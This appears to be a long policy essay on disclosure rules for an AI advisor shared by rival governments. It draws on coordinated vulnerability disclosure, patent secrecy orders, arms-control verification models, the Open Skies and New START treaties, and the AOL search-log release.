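Homomorphic encryption can use far larger ring degrees. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running language models under homomorphic encryption, uses 65,536, which is 256 times as large. Its encryption scheme, CKKS, also depends on Ring-LWE, and the new algorithm applies to some versions of that problem. Cryptographers therefore have good reason to investigate, but it isn't established that the attack would work against homomorphic encryption or how much computation it would take. CIRG's assessment does not discuss the subject.

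CIRG recommends combining methods based on different kinds of mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a method that fails. This would protect the members' future questions but not records that a rival had already copied. The log should therefore contain only commitments, because a 32-byte hash is far too short to hold a ten-page record. Encrypted copies contain the whole record, so they should stay in a few guarded places.

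If someone later breaks the encryption, the harm depends on how long the secret matters. The smallest fishing quota a member would accept is of little use to anyone once the treaty is signed, and a gap in its radar coverage may close in two years. Medical files included in a question about rare cancers could still hurt the patients if they were exposed decades later.

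## The case for tiered and delayed disclosure

Some answers stay sensitive longer than others, so supporters of tiered disclosure argue that no single rule can suit all of a shared advisor's answers. If the members published every answer immediately, criminals would learn of software flaws before anyone could repair them. But a method of protecting wheat might never reach neighboring farmers if every answer stayed confidential.

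### Tiers, delays and compartments

Under tiered disclosure, the more harm an answer could do, the fewer people can read it. An answer about crop disease might be open to everyone, one about banking rules to the seven members, and one about a member's air defences only to the member who asked and the inspectors. Defining the tiers is difficult because an answer that explains how to stop a crop disease may also explain how to spread it.

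The delay before people can read an answer can be a fixed period, like the roughly five years the US Federal Reserve waits before publishing transcripts of its policy meetings. It can also depend on an event, such as the signing of a fishing treaty, with a deadline in case the event never happens. If every answer has the same delay, nobody has to judge each answer's contents, but the delay will be too long for some answers and too short for others.

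Compartmentalizing an answer means giving each person only the part they need. If the advisor finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker needs the full description, but a ministry that runs the program may only need to know which feature to switch off until the flaw is fixed. Unlike a share of a threshold key, each part of the answer is useful on its own. But a clever reader can often guess the rest, since the flaw is probably in the feature being switched off. People who see only one part also have trouble noticing a mistake in the whole answer.

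### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Software researchers have long practiced coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a patch, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch under its *90+30 policy*. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits 30 days after the patch's release so that users can install it. A flaw patched on day 47 therefore becomes public on day 77. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

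A maker that has nearly finished a fix can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90. Google has rarely allowed more time than these rules provide. Google Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ it has since updated, counts ten longer extensions in 2,103 cases. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

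For more than a decade, the team's researchers had let makers choose when to make flaws public. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, so the team adopted deadlines. Makers then fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, but 95 became public before users could get a patch.

Project Zero argues that those 95 reports gave attackers little help. An attack usually needs a chain of several flaws, a report normally describes only one, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have built the whole attack without the report. A shared advisor might describe the whole chain, which would make it much more dangerous to publish its answer before the flaws are fixed.

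Most recent repairs were finished within the 90-day limit. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws from 2026 that makers had fixed by 3 November. The median repair took 42 days, and 54 of the 57 took no more than 90. These figures slightly understate repair times, because the slowest cases are still open. Google, which runs the best-known deadline, does not always meet it. Six more flaws were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products, including two that Project Zero had reported in mid-March. *Reporting Transparency 2025* also lists three repairs that took about 200 days.

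The ninety-day delay before publishing a software flaw is useful because the maker is warned privately on the first day and can work on a fix. If the members of a shared advisor adopted the delay without the private warning, it would give the member who asked a head start without helping the member whom the answer could harm.

Project Zero's experience also counts against a middle tier in which all seven governments read about a flaw while its maker repairs it. The team normally refuses to share reports early with other affected organisations. It has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

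### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that defenders would have it before the public. It did this because it had concluded that the model showed AI could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about a month, the company and these partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

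Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had begun to let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the programme grew in June to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries. That month Anthropic also released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Selected defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

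OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A head start of a few months helps only if defenders can fix flaws that quickly, and many cannot. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches, or about one for every eight reports. Some of the reports were only days old, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But many of these projects depend on volunteers, and by May several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

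Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* nevertheless shortens the deadline for reports made from January 2027, from 90 days to 30 for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest, with possible extensions. A likely reason is that attackers will soon have similar models and find the same flaws. Members who share an advisor would have the same problem with any fixed delay. As private AI systems improve, outsiders will work out the same answers sooner, so secrecy will protect people for less time, even if repairs take as long as before.

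Somebody also has to enforce the deadline. A few weeks after Anthropic opened its public list of findings, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten were still hidden after the 90-day limit.

### Governments that keep flaws for themselves

A government that learns of a software flaw may prefer to use it for espionage rather than report it to the maker. The United States has had a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since 2010. Under its 2017 charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, officials should tell the maker unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. They can also choose something in between, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, which is a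 compartment in the sense used here.

Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* describes a board that reviews security flaws. The board meets monthly and draws its members from ten agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Defense, State, Justice and Treasury. The National Security Agency, which uses such flaws itself, provides the secretariat, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). No private company has a seat, according to a law firm's summary, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The board weighs defence against attacks, use by spies and police, the effect on business, and relations with other countries.

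An agency that finds a flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret, and the other agencies have five working days to respond. If they cannot agree, the board votes. The board normally reviews a decision to keep a flaw secret after a year.

Outsiders know little about the results. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes a single page that intelligence officials released shortly before the Biden administration ended. Ten of the 39 flaws were ones the board had earlier voted to keep secret. The officials did not say how many flaws the government was still keeping, so outsiders cannot check its long-standing claim that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. Disclosing 39 would fit that claim if the board had reviewed 43 flaws, but not if it had reviewed 400.

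Some flaws never reach the board because agencies can skip the review for those they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. A former White House adviser told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and not in the way the charter required.

The members of a shared advisor could avoid part of this problem by publishing how many answers they withhold and how many they release. Copying the board itself would be harder, because its agencies disagree but all answer to one president who can overrule any of them, and seven rival states would have nobody in that position.

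### Secrecy that outlasts its reason

Delays tend to grow when officials can renew them. The US patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if a government agency considers the invention dangerous to national security. Each order lasts up to a year, but agencies can renew it (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, up from 5,915 four years earlier. That fiscal year began with 6,155 orders in force, and officials lifted only 40 and imposed 356 new ones. These figures suggest that a yearly review rarely ends an order, though they do not prove that the government keeps too many secrets, since some of the inventions are probably still dangerous.

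The rules favored secrecy even more during the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes a system in which four agencies reviewed each application, and a recommendation from any one was enough to make it secret. To lift an order, an agency needed the other three to agree. An official record from 1945 mentions a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

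The share of a shared advisor's answers that stay secret could depend heavily on how many members must object to block release. Suppose each of seven members has a 10% chance of objecting to the release of a given answer, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, 52% of answers will stay secret (1 − 0.9⁷). If it takes five, about 0.02% will. In practice, several governments would object to the same sensitive answers, so the gap would be smaller but still large.

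Gross also measured the harm done by wartime secrecy. The patent office lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and filing year, and counted how many were cited by later patents. This let him separate the effect of long secrecy from the effect of officials choosing the more important inventions.

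Among inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than secret patents from 1940, relative to comparable patents that were never secret. The difference appeared mainly in inventions filed three to four years afterwards and then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed the work that built on these inventions rather than permanently prevented it. Firms that received many secrecy orders, especially small firms, also became less likely to patent in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

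Gross found no detectable loss of citations for firms with government research contracts, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention, for example with military suppliers. If so, a tier with a few well-chosen readers would do much less harm than complete secrecy.

The orders appear to have kept the secrets. New technical words from the titles of secret patents suddenly became more common in other patents and in books starting in 1945. So if the members sealed a useful answer by mistake, they would probably keep it hidden and lose several years of improvements on it.

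Automatic release puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the secret. Under a US executive order of 2009, classified records of lasting historical value are declassified after 25 years unless an agency secures an exemption. This helps historians, but 25 years is far too long for most of the answers a shared advisor would give. Automatic release also doesn't stop officials from classifying too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. That is one person's impression, but few outsiders have read as much classified material.

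### Three tiers of AI use in the AI 2040 plan

The drafters of AI 2040, the plan for a joint slowdown by the United States and China, would decide what to record by the risk of each use:

- Extreme risk covers AIs that do AI research. They would have to run inside the monitored development centres, which log their activity.
- High risk covers AIs that help build things such as robots or chip-making equipment, and AIs that do research in dangerous fields, such as work relevant to engineered pandemics. These could run in ordinary data centres, but the operators would have to log what they do. Guards would carry the logs to the development centres for safety researchers to study.
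- Lower risk covers everything else, including chatbots and most work in medicine, law and architecture. These AIs could run without any stored record, although filters would still screen requests for misuse.

Under this scheme, only models behind the frontier could be used without leaving any record. A shared advisor that outperformed every human expert would presumably be at the frontier, so all its consultations would leave a record.

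The currency question shows the weakness of sorting by subject. The drafters don't include finance in their examples of dangerous fields, so a plan to ruin a neighbour's currency would probably count as lower risk, as would a restaurant's accounts. The members could add finance to the list, but then the operators would have to log the restaurant's accounts too.

### Who sorts the answers

If the member that asks also chooses the tier, nearly every answer will end up secret, because disclosure may harm that member badly and unneeded secrecy does it no harm. A quota would force it to choose which answers to seal. If Member A could seal only 20 answers a year, it would not use one on a question about wheat. But it would save them for the answers it most wanted to hide, such as a plan to attack a rival's currency.

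If the other members choose the tier for each answer, they have to read it first, so there is no point in hiding it from them afterward. They could sort from a short summary, but A would write a harmless-sounding one, such as "a study of exchange rates". They could also appoint inspectors to read on their behalf. This would need the same trust as joint inspection and far more staff, because the inspectors would have to sort every answer instead of checking a sample.

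The advisor could assign an answer to a disclosure tier in seconds, without human review. Fable 5 already works somewhat similarly. When its safeguards detect certain sensitive topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. Those mistakes give a customer a slightly worse answer, whereas a shared advisor's mistakes could keep a useful answer from six countries for years or show all of them how to make a weapon.

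The members would also have to trust that the state hosting the advisor had not trained it to seal answers given to the host more often than those given to other members. They could test this by submitting thousands of sample questions, changing only the name of the member that asks, and checking whether the tier changes. This would catch crude favouritism but would be less likely to catch a bias that appeared only in a few rare situations.

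Combining these methods would probably work better than using any one alone. The advisor could propose a tier after writing the answer, since a harmless question may have a dangerous answer. A member that wanted more secrecy for its answer would have to justify it to inspectors, who would read only disputed cases. Each seal would expire on a fixed date unless five members voted to extend it. Members could rely on the inspectors' advice when voting, without reading the answer.

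### What the label gives away

Even if the sorting were perfect, the other governments would learn from a "sealed" label that someone had asked about something important. Software researchers have a milder version of this problem. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would publicly name the maker and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withhold the details. The team believes this hardly helps attackers, because all complex software has flaws. The Schneier on Security post *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) is ambivalent about the change.

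Project Zero's list is also long. In early November 2026 it included more than thirty unrepaired flaws in Apple products, so an attacker would learn very little from one more entry. An entry in a log shared by seven states could reveal more. If the log showed that A had received a sealed answer about banking during a week when its bank shares were falling, the other six could guess what A had asked.

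Anthropic at first withholds most details of the flaws it lists in its public ledger. Until it has told the maintainer, an entry contains only a date and a hash of the finding. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and the project's name only when the disclosure period ends.

The members could copy this, or seal every answer for the first 30 days so that the sensitive ones didn't stand out among the harmless ones. A month's delay would matter little for most wheat research, but in an epidemic it could lead to deaths. The members would therefore want to let an asker release its answer early. If most askers did so whenever they had nothing to hide, the answers that stayed sealed would again attract attention.

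### Placing the three questions

The wheat question belongs in the open tier. All seven members, and preferably the whole world, should get the method at once, or as soon as A has applied for a patent. The advisor would first need to check whether its answer also explained how to make the blight more destructive, and put any such part in a separate compartment.

Coordinated disclosure suits the software question. The maker would get the full description on the first day, and ministries would learn how to protect themselves until a patch was ready. Everyone could read the details 30 days after the patch, or at the deadline if no patch came. But A, the member that asked, would still have weeks or months to use the flaw to break into other countries' computers. To prevent that, the advisor could describe the flaw only to the maker and tell A only that it had found one. Honest governments would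 still get safer software, and spy agencies would have no reason to ask because they wouldn't get the details.

The currency question is hard to assign to a tier because the same answer can be used for both attack and defence. A central bank that wants to protect its own banks and a finance ministry that wants to hurt its rival both need to know how long the rival's reserves would last and which of its banks would fail first. The advisor cannot tell from the analysis which of them will use it.

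No delay suits this question well either. Immediate release might start the panic the analysis describes, while a long delay would protect A if it was planning an attack. Deletions like the IMF's would keep the analysis from traders but not from the other six governments.

The closest equivalent to warning a software maker would be to warn the rival privately, without naming A. But building reserves takes much longer than writing a patch. A might also have asked because its own banks had lent heavily to the rival. Once warned, the rival could stop money from leaving the country, and the loans that worried A would be trapped there. An honest central bank that foresaw this might decide not to ask.

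## Whether publication deters the search for secret advantage

A government that wants to ruin a rival's currency will ask the shared advisor for a plan only if it expects to gain more from the plan than it risks by asking. Publication lowers the gain by shortening the asker's head start. It also raises the risk, because the rival sees who asked and can prepare or retaliate.

### What a secret answer is worth

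Suppose an answer is worth 10 units a month to Member A while nobody else has it, and the other members would need 24 months to work it out themselves. Keeping the answer secret for that long is worth 240 units to A. If the answer becomes public after one month, A gains only 10.

If answers stay confidential and inspectors check them, A can still hope for the full 240. Inspection deters A only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 240. The table assumes that inspectors open 5% of all records at random, as in the earlier example of encrypted records.

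| Rule | A's gain | Chance that others learn A asked | Penalty needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, one hostile question | 240 | 5% | More than 4,800 |
| Confidential, ten hostile questions | 240 | 40% | More than 600 |
| Open after six months, with A's name | 60 | 100% | More than 60 |
| Open after one month, with A's name | 10 | 100% | More than 10 |
| Open at once, with A's name | 0 | 100% | None |

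The penalty includes everything A loses by being caught. If the inspectors expose A's plan after six months, A loses the remaining 180 units, so in the 40% case the other members would have to add a punishment of more than 420 units.

The members would also have to carry out the punishment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act when an opponent breaks a treaty, because it wants to protect the negotiations. If the members punished only half the cases they detected, a penalty of 600 would have to rise to 1,200 to deter as well. An open record depends less on their willingness to punish, because A loses most of its gain even if nobody punishes it.

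These results depend on when A earns the money. If A could earn 200 of its 240 units in the first week by selling the currency, opening the record after a month would reduce its gain very little. The results also depend on how long the answer would otherwise stay exclusive. If rivals with good private systems could find it in three months, secrecy would be worth only 30 units, and opening the record after a month would remove only 20 of that.

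### How much monitoring a rival can safely accept

The arithmetic leaves out the harm exposure does to a peaceful member. Governments negotiating arms limits face the same problem, because inspectors looking for hidden missiles may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

In the model, one state (the builder) could arm in secret, and another (the watcher) wants to prevent this. The watcher either offers a division of what they are disputing or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The builder decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm.

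This invented example leaves out the model's discount for later gains. The disputed issues are worth 100. A war now would give the watcher 60 and the builder 30, and destroy the other 10. A peaceful deal could therefore give the watcher 60 and the builder 40.

The builder gets 40 if it complies. A secret weapons programme would reduce its payoff by 2 and have a one-in-five chance of success, after which the builder could secure 70. If the programme failed unnoticed, the builder would keep its 40. If the watcher caught it, there would be a war and the builder would get 30. With no monitoring, cheating is worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 − 2, or 44, so the builder cheats. To prevent this, the watcher must catch at least half of all failed attempts, the rate at which cheating is worth 40, the same as complying.

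In the model, the builder can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 − 2, or 36. A deal must leave the builder at least 36, so the watcher can get no more than 64. If the inspections taught the watcher enough to get more than 64 from a war, it would rather attack than keep the deal.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a failed attempt | What the watcher would get from a war | Result |
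|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 60 | The builder cheats |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 62 | Both can keep the deal |
| Inspections anywhere | 95% | 70 | The watcher attacks, so the builder refuses |

If limited inspections raised the watcher's figure to 68 instead of 62, none of the three would work.

In Coe and Vaynman's notation, monitoring is good enough to stop secret cheating when

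δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ is the chance that monitoring catches a failed attempt, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two states save by making a deal, W is what the builder gets once armed, V is what it gets if punished, and δ is the discount. In the invented case, if satellites or spies catch half of all failed attempts and there is no discount, both sides of the inequality equal 6. An agreement that needs inspections is possible only if the builder can safely accept the lowest level of openness that satisfies the inequality.

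In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states could always make a deal if monitoring never helped the watcher in a war. However strong the temptation to cheat, the builder could allow enough monitoring that cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

An open record lets other states use the answers they read, whereas arms inspection only shows them what weapons a state has. This difference supports the case for openness, because sharing the answers reduces what a state can gain by cheating. If success brought the builder only 40 instead of 70, cheating would be worth 38 even with no chance of detection, and the builder would not cheat.

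But an open record would also expose an honest member's weaknesses, such as the gap in its radar, so on security it resembles the last row of the table.

### Where governments refused to be inspected

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The security office that had hidden the weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A member that asked to keep a bank question out of an open record could be misjudged in the same way.

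Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain sight, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the naval treaties. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so checking them would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how small its military stocks had become, which might have made its ally France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

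The superpowers had the same worry during the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Negotiators narrowed the inspections, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

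These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they matter even though Coe and Vaynman hand-picked them. The documents show that leaders worried about exposing weaknesses. It is harder to show that the failed talks would have succeeded without that worry, since the governments distrusted one another for many other reasons.

The warships are a poor guide to a shared advisor because members cannot observe each other's questions by satellite. They would need either an open record or a body with access to the log. Coe and Vaynman accept that a third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust it. The CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq shows why they might not.

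### Open Skies and New START

Two treaties gave rivals access to the same information for years. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 1 January 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures. Under Article IX of the text published by the Government of Canada, any member could request copies from the state that made the flight, but had to notify the state that was photographed. Members could use the images only for the treaty's purposes. The arrangement was close to an open record, since 34 governments could see the images any one of them had collected.

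The flights also exposed the interests of the country that ordered them. In a report republished by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation as *Russia Uses Open Skies Treaty to Identify Bombing Targets, U.S. Tells NATO*, Alexandra Bell, a former State Department adviser, pointed out that joint flights showed Washington which American sites Russia was watching. Washington would not have learned this from Russia's use of satellites. This is good evidence that a shared record can reveal what a rival is interested in, though not that exposure deters the rival. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 while the treaty was in force. The treaty didn't restrict troop movements, so exposure carried no agreed penalty.

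The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. It accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and the Pentagon said in its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* that Russia "may use" the treaty for military targeting. Russia denied violating the treaty, then demanded that the remaining members make a legally binding promise not to pass images of Russia to Washington. Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that 16 European states rejected this ultimatum, and Russia left on 18 December 2021. The other 32 members pledged to continue.

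The same dispute could arise over a shared advisor's records. If one of seven members left, it would lose its right to read new answers, but its allies could still forward them. It could then see the remaining members' questions without disclosing its own.

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each government gave the other detailed data on its missiles, bombers and launchers, and notified it of changes. Article VII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) let either side publish the total numbers of weapons, but neither could release the other's more detailed data without agreement. Site diagrams stayed confidential unless both sides agreed to release them.

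The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, and the two presidents extended it for five years in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that Russia suspended its participation in early 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own. It also says that American officials later found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

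For twelve years, the two largest nuclear powers exchanged information that each would have liked to hide, so a shared record between rivals looks feasible. But Russia stopped the exchange during a war, when the United States most wanted the data. A central service could prevent part of this by automatically sending every answer to all members, but a member could still stop asking or move its questions to a private system.

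### Advantages that a government would gladly reveal

A government sometimes wants to reveal what it can do. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), study military capabilities that depend on secrecy, such as a way of tracking an enemy's submarines. Revealing one may frighten the enemy into concessions, but it also tells the enemy what to defend against. They found that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if they doubt that the enemy can counter it.

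Their second condition matters most for a shared advisor. An ordinary software flaw is worth little to spies once its maker has repaired it, so a government would want to keep it secret, and publishing every answer would probably deter it from asking about such flaws. Publication would be less likely to deter a government from asking for a plan to block a rival's only port with ships the rival cannot match, because the rival could read the plan and still be unable to respond. The government might even welcome publication, because the plan would make its threat more believable and it could win concessions without sending the ships.

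In the earlier arithmetic, A's gain falls from 240 to 10 only if all of it depends on secrecy. If A could keep 6 of its 10 monthly units after the rival read the plan, opening the record after one month would still leave A with 10 + 23 × 6, or 148. The members would then also need the threat of punishment, although an open record would at least make A easy to identify.

### Members with more factories and soldiers

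Equal access to an answer doesn't give members an equal ability to use it. Suppose all seven members read a design for a better battery on the same day, but A's factories can produce it twelve months before anyone else's. If A gains 10 units a month from that lead, it gains 120 in total without keeping any secret. If a small member had asked for the design, its question would have benefited A.

American officers made a similar complaint about Open Skies. According to the Stimson Center, General Vincent Stewart told Congress that the number of pictures Russia could collect, and what it could do with them, gave it "a significant advantage". The other members could also get the images, but he thought Russia got more out of them.

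The same treaty also suggests, in reply, that shared information can help a weak state most if the strong one already has other sources. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that most of America's European allies had no reconnaissance satellites and relied on the shared images. The United States had excellent satellites, so it probably gained less from the images. It still flew over Russia under the treaty nearly three times as often as Russia flew over it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

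Under confidentiality, A would still have its factories, and it could ask for the battery design itself and begin production before the others knew the design existed. With an open record, the others would at least have a warning and a chance to buy licences or pool their factories. But a small member would lose the chance to build up a business in secret before A noticed. The members could give small states a few months of exclusive use, but they would have to exclude questions about weapons and currencies, since a small state can misuse a head start too.

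### Harmless questions with a hostile purpose

A hostile member could avoid asking for a plan. Over a year, it might ask how ports store grain, how insurers price voyages through a war zone, and how long a city's bakeries can manage without deliveries. An honest trade ministry could use each answer, but together the answers would describe how to starve a neighbour that imports its food.

Intelligence agencies recognised early that a rival could learn something useful without seeing a secret document. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes a 1951 estimate in which the CIA expected inspections to give each side "collateral" information about matters such as training, maintenance and the general state of the economy. The CIA thought the United States would gain relatively more, because the Soviet Union was otherwise so closed. The Soviet government likewise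 objected in the test-ban talks of the late 1950s that compulsory inspections would yield information unrelated to nuclear tests.

A member's head start lasts until the others understand the answers, which may be long after they receive them. If they read A's questions on the first day but take nine months to see how the answers fit together, A has nine months alone with its plan, worth 90 units. Opening the record sooner would not shorten that time.

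The best reply is that other governments could have their own AI systems search the whole log for such combinations, every day if they liked, which they could not do if the log were confidential. Judging A's intentions from its questions would be difficult, but the neighbour could buy extra grain without being sure of them. This cheap precaution would make any plan A had less valuable, and nobody would have to accuse A, which might be innocent.

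A could still put the most revealing question to a private system, or have an ally ask it. The search would be more reliable against a government that needed the shared advisor for every step.

### Telling every member how to attack

If A asks how to disable a type of power station, an open record gives six more governments the means to do it, including some that would never have thought of it. If the method works only for whoever acts first, those governments may also hurry to use it before the stations' owners can protect themselves.

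Supporters can answer that A would not ask if it knew that everyone would read the plan, and a dangerous answer that nobody requests cannot spread. On this view, the members should judge an open record mainly by the hostile questions it prevents, and only partly by the harm from those that members ask anyway.

That reply is weaker for questions asked in good faith. A government that wants to protect its own power stations isn't seeking a head start, so losing one wouldn't deter it from asking, and the answer could still include a plan for attacking everyone's power stations. A reckless government might also ask because it expected to suffer less than its neighbours if everybody had the plan.

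The more harm publication adds to a dangerous answer, the more dangerous questions it must deter to reduce total harm. Suppose a dangerous answer does three times as much harm, on average, when all seven members have it as when only the asker does. An open record then reduces total harm only if it prevents more than two-thirds of the questions that would produce such answers. For software flaws that a maker can repair in days, publication might add little harm, so the required share would be much lower. For a weapon that nobody can defend against, even preventing nine questions in ten might not be enough.

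## What a log of questions reveals about those who ask

Governments that search a shared advisor's log for signs of an attack have to guess a member's plans from its questions. Member A may ask the same questions about a rival's currency whether it is planning an attack or protecting its own banks. The rival can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much the questions should alarm it.

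### How far currency questions should raise suspicion

The rival needs three numbers, all invented here. In an ordinary month, the chance that A is planning an attack is 0.1%. If A is planning one, it has an 80% chance of asking a run of questions about the rival's reserves, its weakest banks and how fast investors would leave. If A is peaceful, it has a 4% chance of asking the same questions, because its risk managers need to know the same things. The chance of an attack, given the questions, is then:

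(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.04) ≈ 0.02

Seeing the questions should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of an attack about 20-fold, but only to 2%. In 100,000 such months, A would plan 100 attacks and ask the questions before 80 of them. It would also ask them in 3,996 peaceful months, so if the questions were treated as an alarm, about 98% of alarms would be false. With seven members, the log would produce three or four false alarms a year and a true one about every 15 years. Finance ministries would probably stop reading the alarms long before a true one came.

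The false alarms are so common because attacks are rare: the base rate, or the chance of an attack before anyone has read the questions, is very low. It rises when two governments are quarrelling, but in a financial crisis honest members ask more questions too:

| Situation | Chance of attack before the questions | Chance that an attacker asks them | Chance that a peaceful member asks them | Chance of attack after the questions |
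|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 0.1% | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| Political quarrel, calm markets | 5% | 80% | 4% | 51% |
| Political quarrel, financial crisis | 5% | 80% | 40% | 10% |

A more specific question would help. Suppose that in an ordinary month A also asks how to sell the currency without attracting attention, and that an attacker is 25 times as likely as a peaceful member to ask this. The chance of an attack rises from 2% to 33%. But a central bank that wants to sell risky holdings without starting a panic has the same reason to ask. If that makes an attacker only five times as likely to ask, the chance rises to 9%.

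If an emergency credit line would save the rival 500 units in an attack, even a 2% chance of attack makes it worth paying up to 10 units to have one ready.

The six other governments could detect A's own troubles from the log much more reliably than its plots, because banks get into difficulty far more often than governments attack currencies. Suppose one of A's large banks is close to failing in 2% of months. In half of those months A asks how to rescue a bank, and it asks the same question as an exercise in 1% of the other months. A reader who sees the question should put the chance that a large bank is close to failing at about 50%.

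### The AOL release

Removing the askers' names would protect them less than it seems. Around 31 July 2006, AOL, an American internet company, posted three months of its users' web searches on its research site, with numbers in place of user names. The list contained about 20 million searches. World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) puts the number of accounts at 657,426.

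In The New York Times, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) followed the searches of search user No. 4417749. This person had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters soon identified the user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who had also searched for "numb fingers" and "60 single men".

AOL withdrew the data and apologised, but other people had already copied the files. Its spokesman called the release "a screw up" and an innocent attempt to give academics new research tools (statement reprinted in Arrington, 2006, *AOL*). The World Privacy Forum asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to treat the release as an unfair or deceptive practice.

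Singling out one of 657,426 accounts takes about 20 clues that each rule out half the remaining candidates, compared with only three for one of seven members. A single question that mentions a fishing fleet and a fixed exchange rate might be enough to identify the member who asked it.

The reporters could trace Arnold because all her searches had the same number. The members could leave such numbers out so that nobody could link one question to the next. But a run of currency questions from one government would then look like unrelated questions from several, and the rival would lose its warning.

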